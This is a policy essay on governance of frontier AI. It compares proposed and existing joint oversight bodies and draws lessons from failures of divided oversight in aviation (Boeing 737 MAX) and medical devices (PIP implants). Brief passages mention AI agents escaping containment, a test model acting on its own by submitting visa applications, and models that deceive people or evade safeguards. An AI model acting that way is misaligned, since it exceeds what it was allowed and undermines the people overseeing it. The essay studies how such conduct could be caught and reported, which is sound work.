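Expertise is scarce whichever approach a government chooses. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, that an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI, and that another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Cuéllar, as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, later welcomed the state's November recommendations. The people who design the rules, administer them and work under them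 come from the same small group, so a regulator cannot rely on professional distance alone. These moves do not show that anyone's advice was biased.

The argument for flexibility is strongest for test methods and safety techniques, which go out of date quickly. It is much weaker for the duty to report an escaped agent within two days, or to show an evaluator the logs. Those duties will not go out of date with the next model, and without them the state cannot get the evidence needed for better rules.

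## What joint bodies have been proposed or built for AI?

California, the EU and the US government leave each oversight decision to a single party, most often the developer. Since at least 2023, some researchers, executives and officials have proposed that the parties decide together, but the organisations that exist so far mostly bring together parties of one kind.

### The consortium proposal of 2023

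In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed an intermediary between developers, evaluators and governments. They used "societal-scale risks" to mean threats to whole nations or to large systems such as finance and supply chains. They blamed the poor state of testing on several coordination failures.

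There were few evaluators, and most had close ties to the companies they tested. The paper lists six in September 2023 and credits only one, the research institute RAND, with a strong record of objective work. One of the paper's writers worked for Apollo Research, which was on the list. Adding evaluators would not necessarily help. If a report from any accredited evaluator were enough to satisfy a licence, strict evaluators would lose customers to lax ones.

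Testing effort was also badly distributed, since half the evaluators could test for deception while nobody tested for long-term planning. People learned of a dangerous ability through personal contacts and academic papers. Developers had no agreed way to respond together, such as by pausing work on every model likely to share the ability.

Under the proposal, a developer would apply to the consortium before training a large model. Based mainly on computing power, the consortium would decide whether the system was at the frontier or belonged to an earlier, better understood generation. It could then assign evaluators certified for particular risks, and each would recommend approval or rejection. If an evaluator found a new danger, the consortium would warn the others, coordinate a response and revise its standards.

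A central office reduces the number of links needed between organisations. Six developers, twelve evaluators and ten governments would need 378 links if every pair dealt with each other directly, but only 28 if each dealt with the central office. The drawback is that a warning goes no further if the central office misjudges it, as OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged the alert of 27 June.

The companies that build and test AI models might not share in the consortium's decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted that developers and evaluators should have equal rights, and suggested that members with a conflict of interest might take part without helping to decide. Evaluators would have conflicts too, because the consortium would certify them and set their prices. A strict version of the rule might work well, but it would leave the decisions to academics, officials and civil society, with the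 companies as advisers.

The proposal leaves open how the body would be funded. Money could come from dues that evaluators pay out of the fees they charge developers, from governments, or from both. One precedent is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where states pay according to national income but have one vote each. Larger payers have sometimes sought more influence there and mostly failed. AI companies may be harder to resist because they could withdraw access to their models as well as their money.

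Accountability is the weakest part of the plan. If an evaluator wrongly approved a model, it could blame the consortium's standard, the consortium could blame the evaluator's test, and a government could say it had relied on both. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want outside audits to make the consortium transparent, but these might show only how the approval happened, not who should answer for it. They accept that a consortium is only one possible solution and that the need for coordination is the more important lesson, a narrower claim that their evidence supports much better.

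### Organisations with one kind of member

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members are developers, who fund it and decide what to share with it. It cannot stop a release, so each company still answers for its own models. The Forum would be a natural place for one developer to warn the others about a contractor's open network. But neither the contractor, Irregular, nor Britain's AISI, whose own trouble began the day after Anthropic identified its incidents, would have taken part.

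The AI Evaluator Forum does for evaluators roughly what the Frontier Model Forum does for developers. It can propose minimum terms for assessments but cannot charge developers a fee or force them to grant access, and each member is responsible for its own tests. Together, the members probably know a lot about how different companies behave, but they learned it under confidentiality agreements with developers, which limit what they can tell one another.

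Governments meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They founded it in November 2024 as a network of "AI Safety Institutes" and renamed it after a meeting in San Diego a year later, when Britain became its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United States and the EU among the members. Common methods let a Japanese institute rely on a British test, which saves scarce staff time. The Network has no authority over developers, and its members answer separately to their own governments.

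### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after the companies signed the White House Accord. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. All are government officials, so the Force itself is not a joint body.

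The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the President's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The 120 days end on 12 February 2027, about two weeks after the reported deadline for minimum standards under the Accord, so the companies may get their standards before officials finish studying the risks.

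Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the Accord, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The group could become a joint body, because the Accord's signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. It will be a joint standard-setting body if the companies get an equal say with the officials, but will remain a government committee if Clayton and Cairncross consult the companies and then decide themselves. Evaluators have not been promised a place in the signatories' meetings.

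Michael's job is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week, its leaders told AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it is unclear what they could do if a company reported late. The Force had no role in enforcing the Accord when it launched, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that nobody knew whether the new role included setting standards or reviewing models.

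Ferguson has legal powers through the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating AI companies. This gives the companies a reason to take the warning seriously. It may also make them careful about what they report, since the official who hears of an incident could later penalise them for it.

### Hassabis's Standards Body

In early July 2026 the US government was negotiating voluntary standards for the release of new models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). On 14 July Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His Frontier AI Standards Body could be a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. The industry would provide most of its funding.

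The body would choose benchmarks, revise them regularly, and treat any model that scored high enough as a frontier model. Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs that an AI agent deceives people or evades its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help where national security was at stake. The body would first consult developers about the tests and later write its own secret tests, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

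Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This rule could apply to foreign models and to open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

Thirty days covers the 20 working days that evaluators often need. But "up to" sets only a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model three days before launch and still comply. Even the full 30 days leaves almost no time to fix a fault and retest. A 30-day minimum that restarts after any major change to the model would be better.

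The move from voluntary to compulsory review would be the biggest change. A private body cannot by itself bar a product from the American market, so Congress or an agency with suitable powers would have to act. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests had been shown to work. If developers had a say, those who feared the tests could keep calling them unready. A statute could instead set a date for compulsory review and let the overseeing agency postpone it only if it published its reasons.

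Open models would be hard to cover. A foreign company that publishes a model's weights online does not need to launch it in the United States. The rule might keep American cloud services from offering the model but not stop people from making private copies. Like other checks before release, the review would also miss work inside the laboratory, where the body would only encourage developers to maintain strong security.

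The board's membership is also unsettled. Hassabis's essay lists independent technical experts and open-source representatives, while TechCentral's account of the plan also includes industry and government. A board of outsiders funded by the industry would resemble an ordinary regulator with an unusual source of money, whereas developers with seats on the board would be voting on their rivals' models. Hassabis does not say in the essay who would answer for a wrong clearance in either case.

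Hassabis told Axios that the other major lab leaders agreed with the plan at a high level, and that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). A week after the essay, Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described growing support, including praise from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Agreement among such rivals is useful, but it came a month after the government had intervened against Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies probably supported the plan partly because they wanted a more predictable overseer. The high-level agreement also does not cover the board, the budget or the power to refuse a release, where the companies' interests are most likely to conflict.

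### The Treasury-backed variant

The administration had a similar plan. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent agency that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan would give a larger role in setting safety standards to the AI companies and to financial firms worried about cyberattacks. Wiles was reviewing it in July, and Trump had not yet looked at it.

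The SEC was an odd choice to oversee the AI agency. It has experience supervising self-regulatory organisations, but none in judging whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. OpenAI and Anthropic were also still private companies, although both were considering going public. Claims Journal describes the AI agency's funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role as unclear.

The plan appears to have stalled. In September the administration chose the voluntary Accord, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account. But part of the idea survives. Bessent sits on the Force, and Clayton, a former SEC chairman, has pointed to how financial regulators worked out risk models with their industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let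 industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

That would keep the industry's role and drop the independent agency, the more valuable half of the plan. In the model by DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, a self-regulatory organisation enforces just enough to keep the government from stepping in. A president who has ruled out regulation has already removed much of the organisation's reason to enforce.

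| Body | Who sits on it | Who pays | What it may see | What it decides | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium (proposed 2023) | Developers and evaluators, perhaps with unequal rights | Undecided | Results from the evaluators it certifies | Standards, certificates and who tests what | Unsettled |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers | Its members | What members share | Common practices, which do not bind | Each company |
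| AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluators | No compulsory source | What members' contracts let them share | Minimum terms to ask for | Each evaluator |
| International Network | Nine countries and the EU | Governments | What members share | Common ways of measuring | Each government |
| Super Intelligence Force | Federal officials | The federal government | What developers report | Advice and federal coordination | Its leaders, to the President |
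| Standards Body (Hassabis) | Technical experts and open-source representatives, perhaps others | Mostly the industry | Frontier models, up to 30 days before release | Test results at first, later entry to the US market | Unsettled, under federal oversight |
| Treasury-backed agency | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Standards and the vetting of models | The agency, to the SEC |

Only the consortium and the two FINRA-style proposals could be joint across roles, and none of the three exists.

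### Five problems and a proposed separation

In their Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a FINRA-style body could work but see five unresolved problems. The first is independence. Industry funding resembles the arrangement in which bond issuers paid for their own ratings, and even a board with a majority of public members can come to favour the industry as those members acquire interests of their own.

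The second problem is national security, because the tests would produce findings that are state secrets. If the intelligence agencies take over, the body becomes their subsidiary without their usual protections. If the body keeps the agencies out, dangerous abilities may go unexamined until an adversary finds them.

The third problem is legitimacy. Allies may not accept an American body that the industry pays for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy. The fourth and fifth problems are practical. Developers grant access release by release, at their own discretion, and employ most of the people who could run good tests. The science of measurement is immature, so a certificate may be out of date as soon as the model changes.

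Nguyen and colleagues' main remedy is to separate three functions from the start. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for the infrastructure, the shared tools on which everyone runs tests, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining RAND's experience in secret research with the Center for Democracy and Technology's knowledge of civil rights.

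This is much better than a single industry-funded board, largely because it divides accountability. But none of the three functions covers deciding whether to allow or stop a release. Under Hassabis's plan, passing the test would eventually settle that question. If different organisations are responsible for the tests, tools and specifications, somebody still has to weigh the result, and a regulator is the obvious candidate.

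Tools and tests may also be hard to keep separate. If the companies' shared software cannot run an agent for longer than a day, evaluators who depend on it will miss behaviour that appears on the fifth day, so they should be free to change the tools or use others. The funding rule is also difficult, because Nguyen and colleagues want no dollar generated by an AI company to influence the specifications. Read strictly, this excludes foundations whose wealth comes from AI shares, which would leave mainly public money.

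Their other remedies are easier to accept. Multi-year agreements would tie a company's funding to access, including access to internal models, so that the company could not quietly withdraw funding or access. The body would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one version of a model, and would label its early findings provisional. Allied governments and public interest groups would have reserved seats, though countries without a seat would still depend on a duty to notify victims.

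### What the parties could do better together

The most practical argument for a joint body is that qualified evaluators are scarce. If California, the federal government, Britain and the EU each try to hire a full team, they will bid against one another and against the developers. A joint body could employ one good team, and companies could lend it engineers. But a shared laboratory could do the same for several regulators while each still made its own decisions, and the engineers on loan could build test tools without voting on the results.

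At present, one evaluator may give a model ten attempts at a task and another a hundred, so a higher score is weak evidence that a model is more dangerous. Common tests, tools and reporting rules would make results much more comparable, but they would also lead every evaluator to miss the same problems. A regulator could therefore require the common test for comparison and a different one for safety.

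A public office required to pass on urgent warnings can send them to every developer and evaluator within hours without a vote, so a joint body isn't the only way to speed them up. Michael's reporting system could become such an office. It will help other companies only if the government shares what it learns, and officials who usually handle intelligence may be slow to do so.

The need to handle secret findings is perhaps the best reason for a single body. An evaluator that discovers a model can design a new pathogen should not publish the details, and its staff may not have the clearance to discuss them with the officials who would understand them. Nguyen and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of the ability. A small group with clearances would help evaluators design tests but would not write them.

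The tiers should exist before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits. A single channel makes sense for secret findings, since each extra recipient could leak them. This favors using one competent public office with cleared staff, and there is little reason to show the details to a board that includes rival developers.

### Industry control and the missing public

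Developers can influence a joint body by sitting on its board, paying its staff, lending it engineers and owning the models it tests. A public majority on the board is therefore a weak safeguard if the companies can still cut the budget. A compulsory levy would protect the body's funding, and a legal right of access would protect its ability to test models. Together, these measures would give developers much less power over the body, but also less reason to want a seat on it.

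Other groups have even less influence. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* criticised an earlier plan for a working group that reportedly included only government and industry. It warned that the plan "risks formalizing collaboration with the very companies being evaluated" and excludes independent researchers, labour representatives, consumer advocates and state regulators. The Super Intelligence Force has instructions to engage with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, but they have no vote.

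Giving citizens' representatives seats would help, but a few of them among technical experts can easily end up approving what they cannot check. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest public forums and deliberative polls, in which ordinary people discuss an issue before giving their views. These suit the question of how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a matter of values. An elected legislature could then set that level, and voters could remove its members, which they cannot do with delegates from Google or RAND.

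### Antitrust

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices or output. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that the signatories' promise to meet regularly and establish standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

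A joint body's antitrust risk would depend on what its members agree on. A warning about an open network does not restrict competition. Common safety tests are riskier, because large companies could choose tests that smaller ones cannot afford. A slowdown is an agreement to produce less, or at least later, and Hassabis wants the body he proposes to be able to coordinate one. The 2023 consortium would have had a similar problem with evaluators' prices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that antitrust law also covers nonprofits and suggest an exception might be possible.

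Congress could write an antitrust exemption, though a broad one would also protect a cartel that called its output limits a safety measure. Ferguson's agency enforces antitrust law and could explain what it considers acceptable, but private plaintiffs could still sue. A cleaner option would be for a public authority with statutory power to order the slowdown, because each company could then obey without agreeing on anything with its rivals. The developers could supply evidence beforehand, and the authority would answer for the decision.

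### A single target for spies

Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with early access to every leading model to become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. Concentrating models in one body can raise the chance of losing them all at once, even if the average loss stays the same. In a hypothetical case, each organisation has a 5 percent chance each year of having all the models it holds stolen. If one body holds unreleased models from six developers, there is a 5 percent chance that all six are stolen. If six evaluators hold one each and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one rises to about 26 percent, but the chance of losing all six is practically zero. The average loss is 0.3 models a year in both cases.

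Keeping the models in one well-guarded building is safer than spreading them across six ordinary ones if a single stolen model is enough for a catastrophe, but spreading them is safer if the main worry is that a foreign state could catch up with the whole American industry at once. The numbers also depend on security being equal, whereas a central body could afford better guards and would attract better spies.

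The body can avoid much of this by never holding the models. Its staff could test them on the developers' machines, as embedded assessors do, and take away only the results. Those results would still be worth stealing, since a list of a model's weaknesses would help someone attack it. The body should store each developer's results separately, and no staff member should be able to open all of them.

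### Slow consensus

Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected the consortium's founding members to agree on its first standards by consensus. Consensus gives every member a reason to comply, but it takes time and favours the most reluctant member. If each of nine members is 90 percent likely to accept a draft, independently of the others, all nine will accept it only 39 percent of the time, so they will usually need to weaken the draft or negotiate again.

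Joint bodies can be quick when their members want the same thing. The paper cites FIRST, a forum of computer security teams, which has to adopt standards quickly because new threats keep appearing. Developers deciding on a rival's release, or on a test that their own model may fail, have interests that are much less aligned. Majority voting would speed up decisions on ordinary standards but would be too slow to stop an agent that is already attacking someone. A joint body would still have to let one named official order an immediate stop and put the case to the other members afterwards.

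## How has divided oversight worked in other industries?

Aviation and medicine have divided oversight among separate parties for decades, so we can learn more from their records than from those of the AI bodies, most of which have yet to decide anything. Two of the best documented cases are failures. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's employees approve most of a new airliner, and a German certifier approved the quality system of a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A third case, the American accident investigator, is generally considered a success.

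### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety standards for American aircraft, decides whether a new design meets them, and can ground a type that proves dangerous. The manufacturer must show that its design complies. Congress lets the FAA delegate much of the checking, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years because it cannot employ enough specialists in every part of a modern aircraft.

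*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of how this worked on that aircraft. Under the old system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of them manufacturers' employees, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Between 2005 and 2009, the FAA introduced Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a company and, if the company is experienced, lets it choose the engineers. About 1,500 Boeing employees became "authorized representatives", who examined Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and supervised them.

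The FAA office that oversaw the representatives had about 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. That is roughly one engineer for every 62 representatives, and the engineers also had their own certification work.

The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk items to Boeing and keep anything novel or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The tasks it first kept and later delegated included safety documents for the software that contributed to two fatal crashes.

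### What the FAA did not learn

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

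Boeing's representatives knew several things that might have changed the FAA's mind. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew of the test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

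In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed with this plan. Boeing disputes the committee's reading of that meeting and points out that the team decided to keep using the name MCAS. In 2016 another representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Boeing reviewed these concerns internally, and the FAA never heard about them.

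In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in an audit that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX. This is more troubling than a broken rule would have been, because enforcing the process would not have prevented the crashes. The auditors found that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an existing model. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airliner first certified in 1967, so Boeing had good commercial reasons to stress how little had changed.

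AI developers may develop the same habit, because the EU's Code of Practice exempts models similar to earlier safe ones from external evaluation. A company with a launch date will tend to judge its new model very similar to the old one, even if the company has added a feature that lets the model act without asking the user.

### Did close working relations cause the failure?

Opponents of joint oversight can cite Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning, with some evidence. FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56 percent of respondents from the certification service thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Only a quarter of the safety staff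 took part, and discontented employees may have been more likely to respond.

Boeing's influence on the FAA continued after the crashes. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests when the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, something Boeing had misjudged before the crashes.

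But the engineers who understood the software were not working closely together. Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to limit the number of questions the agency received. An international panel of aviation authorities, which reviewed the certification at the FAA's request, found that these layers kept people from communicating concerns freely. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the old one was stricter, because engineers knew they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would. The FAA's own offices also failed to keep one another informed about MCAS.

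Closeness between the FAA and Boeing partly explains the failure. Senior people at the FAA were too ready to accommodate Boeing, while the engineers had too little contact. Boeing also rewarded the MAX's chief project engineer with restricted stock options for keeping to the production schedule. An AI regulator could let its technical staff talk freely to a developer's engineers while keeping the decision away from anyone with a stake in the schedule.

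The FAA alone issued the certificate, so the arrangement was not a joint oversight body either. Its particular weakness was that each representative worked for both Boeing and the FAA. In a Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. A developer's delegate on a joint AI board would be in a similar position, owing a duty to the public while drawing a salary from the developer. An embedded assessor is better placed if an outside organisation pays and supervises them.

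A joint board might not have heard about the ten-second test either. Boeing would have chosen its own delegate, and the representatives who knew about the test kept quiet even though they were supposed to act for the regulator. A duty to disclose such results would have been a more direct remedy.

### How Congress changed delegation

Congress adopted that remedy in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Airliner manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can manoeuvre the aircraft without direct input from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate the review of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react. It must also approve the representatives a manufacturer chooses and give them advisers inside the agency. A supervisor who interferes with the representatives' work can face a civil penalty.

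The Act therefore keeps delegation but makes it clearer who does what. Progress since then has been uneven. Two months after the Act passed, Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the inspector general thought the FAA needed to strengthen its oversight beyond the changes it had already made. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two of the audit's 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on changed products. In 2024, an expert panel required by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised its representatives, which made retaliation harder but still possible.

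In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. It began returning the task in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. Alternating is a sensible way to restore trust because the FAA can compare its own inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's representatives on the same production line.

AI products change faster than aircraft. Boeing sketched MCAS in 2012, and the FAA approved the aircraft in 2017. A single important redesign in those years left officials with outdated information. A frontier developer may change a model, its tools and its safeguards several times in a few months, so an AI regulator that copied the FAA's process would nearly always be judging an old version. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining deep periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance,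 with automatic monitoring and a fresh review after any major change. That would suit AI better, but somebody other than the developer has to define what counts as a major change.

### The certifier that did not open the books

In Europe, private certifiers called notified bodies decide whether many medical devices may go on sale. When the breast implant scandal broke, EU law set the standard, and manufacturers tested their own products and chose and paid their certifiers. The certifiers judged each manufacturer's design and quality system and could withdraw their certificates. National authorities supervised the certifiers and could take dangerous devices off the market.

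The French implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German company TÜV Rheinland as its certifier. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. In 2010, French authorities discovered that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

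Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered that PIP was not buying an approved silicone if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. A German appeal court rejected her claim. It held that TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious.

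The next German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the European rules required. The judges answered that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, although the rules gave it the power to do all of these. It did have a "duty to be alert", and had to take every step necessary to meet its obligations if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. The court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), adds that certifiers are there to protect the people who use the devices, which contradicts the German appeal court. But national law decides whether those people can claim damages. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

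The duty to be alert is weaker than it sounds, because a certifier that warns the factory before each visit and doesn't read the invoices will seldom find the evidence that triggers it. Looking less closely therefore makes the duty less likely to apply. The duty to warn the authorities has the same flaw. TÜV had to inform its national authority if it suspended or withdrew a certificate, but it could hardly do so over a fraud it hadn't noticed. Likewise, an AI evaluator that agrees to test only a finished model and never asks for the incident logs could truthfully say that it saw nothing alarming.

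### How Europe tightened the rules

The European Commission first tightened the rules for certifiers in 2013. The relevant annex, held in Britain's legislation archive as *Interpretation of the criteria set out in Annex 8 to Directive 90/385/EEC* (2020), requires certifiers to have the necessary resources in-house for each kind of device they assess. They must also check their subcontractors' competence and bind them by written agreements on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This matters for AI because a large consulting firm could win an audit on its reputation and then subcontract the difficult tests.

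Seven weeks after the Schmitt judgment, the EU replaced the old directive with *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Certifiers must now inspect each manufacturer every year, and at least once every five years they must also make a surprise visit and test a sample of its products. Experts from the Commission and other member states help assess a certifier before its own government approves it. This limited joint work makes it harder for one country to attract business with a lenient certifier, though the government still makes the final decision.

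Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers under the new rules, so the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits remains. Certifiers also could not handle the extra work in time, so in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to meet the new standard. A government that suddenly required deep audits of every frontier model could face a similar backlog, because few AI evaluators exist.

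Brundage and colleagues want AI to have an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The PIP breast implant case supports the idea but also shows its limits, because national authorities already supervised the certifiers and TÜV still did not inspect PIP's business records. An AI body would have to repeat some audits itself, as the colleges in the Gujarat experiment did, rather than inspect the auditors' paperwork.

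The main difference is that there are settled tests for silicone and for the factory smoke in Gujarat, but not for AI. Surprise visits to an AI developer would therefore be most useful for checking facts about its conduct, such as whether a monitoring system was running on the days the company claims.

### Was division to blame?

Both failures happened in systems with separate roles for manufacturer, checker and regulator. Some problems came from the division itself, because information did not pass from one party to the next. Others came from unclear duties or a lack of staff, and in one case the responsible party used its authority badly.

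| Failure | Kind | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's representatives did not pass on the ten-second test | Division itself | A legal duty to disclose |
| FAA officials removed MCAS from the manual without knowing about its redesign | Division itself | A rule that a major change reopens earlier approvals |
| Boeing's employees acted for both Boeing and the FAA | Unclear division | Representatives whom the regulator approves and protects |
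| TÜV could inspect implants and invoices but did not have to | Unclear division | Compulsory surprise visits and product tests |
| The FAA had 24 engineers for 1,500 representatives | Unfunded division | More staff, or less delegation |
| FAA managers overruled their specialists in Boeing's favour | An owner who failed | Written reasons and an outside investigator |

The two failures in the top rows of the table count against divided accountability, but merging the parties might not have prevented them. The FAA's offices did not tell one another what they knew about MCAS, even though they belonged to a single agency.

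The shortage of staff was a choice. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions warned the agency that its reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent. They said it was flawed to rely on audits after certification and on a profit-making company to reach the right findings alone. Unions have an interest in keeping jobs, but the crashes confirmed their warning on this point.

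The FAA had also been timid with penalties. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle two enforcement cases and 11 investigations, in which the agency had found that some of its representatives were acting for Boeing instead. The House committee compares this with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion over the five years when most of the violations occurred, which works out to about 1.5 cents for every $100 of profit. The FAA could demand another $24 million if Boeing broke the settlement, but even the combined $36 million would have been trivial next to those profits.

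### An investigator that can fault the regulator

Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to find out why accidents happen. The board was part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and relied on the department for money and administrative support. Congress ended this arrangement with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. It reasoned that an investigator has to criticise the agencies that regulate transport, and can do this properly only if it is "totally separate and independent" from them.

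The DC-10 cargo door failures of the 1970s show that an independent investigator can identify a hazard and recommend a fix but cannot make the regulator act. In 1972 a cargo door came off an American Airlines DC-10 in flight, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB, then still part of the Department of Transportation, recommended changes to the door. The FAA had the power to order them but chose to rely on an informal understanding with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

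The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot write rules, ground aircraft or fine anyone. It makes recommendations, and the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department and explain any refusal. This power is modest, but it creates a public record of which recommendations were rejected and by whom, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot later claim it was not warned.

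The board also works closely with the parties it may criticise. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA can help its staff gather facts, since they know the aircraft best. They take no part in the analysis, and only the board's members vote on the cause. The law bars the board's reports from use as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide things from its investigators. An AI investigator could copy this arrangement fairly easily. For example, OpenAI's engineers could explain the logs without voting on whether OpenAI was at fault.

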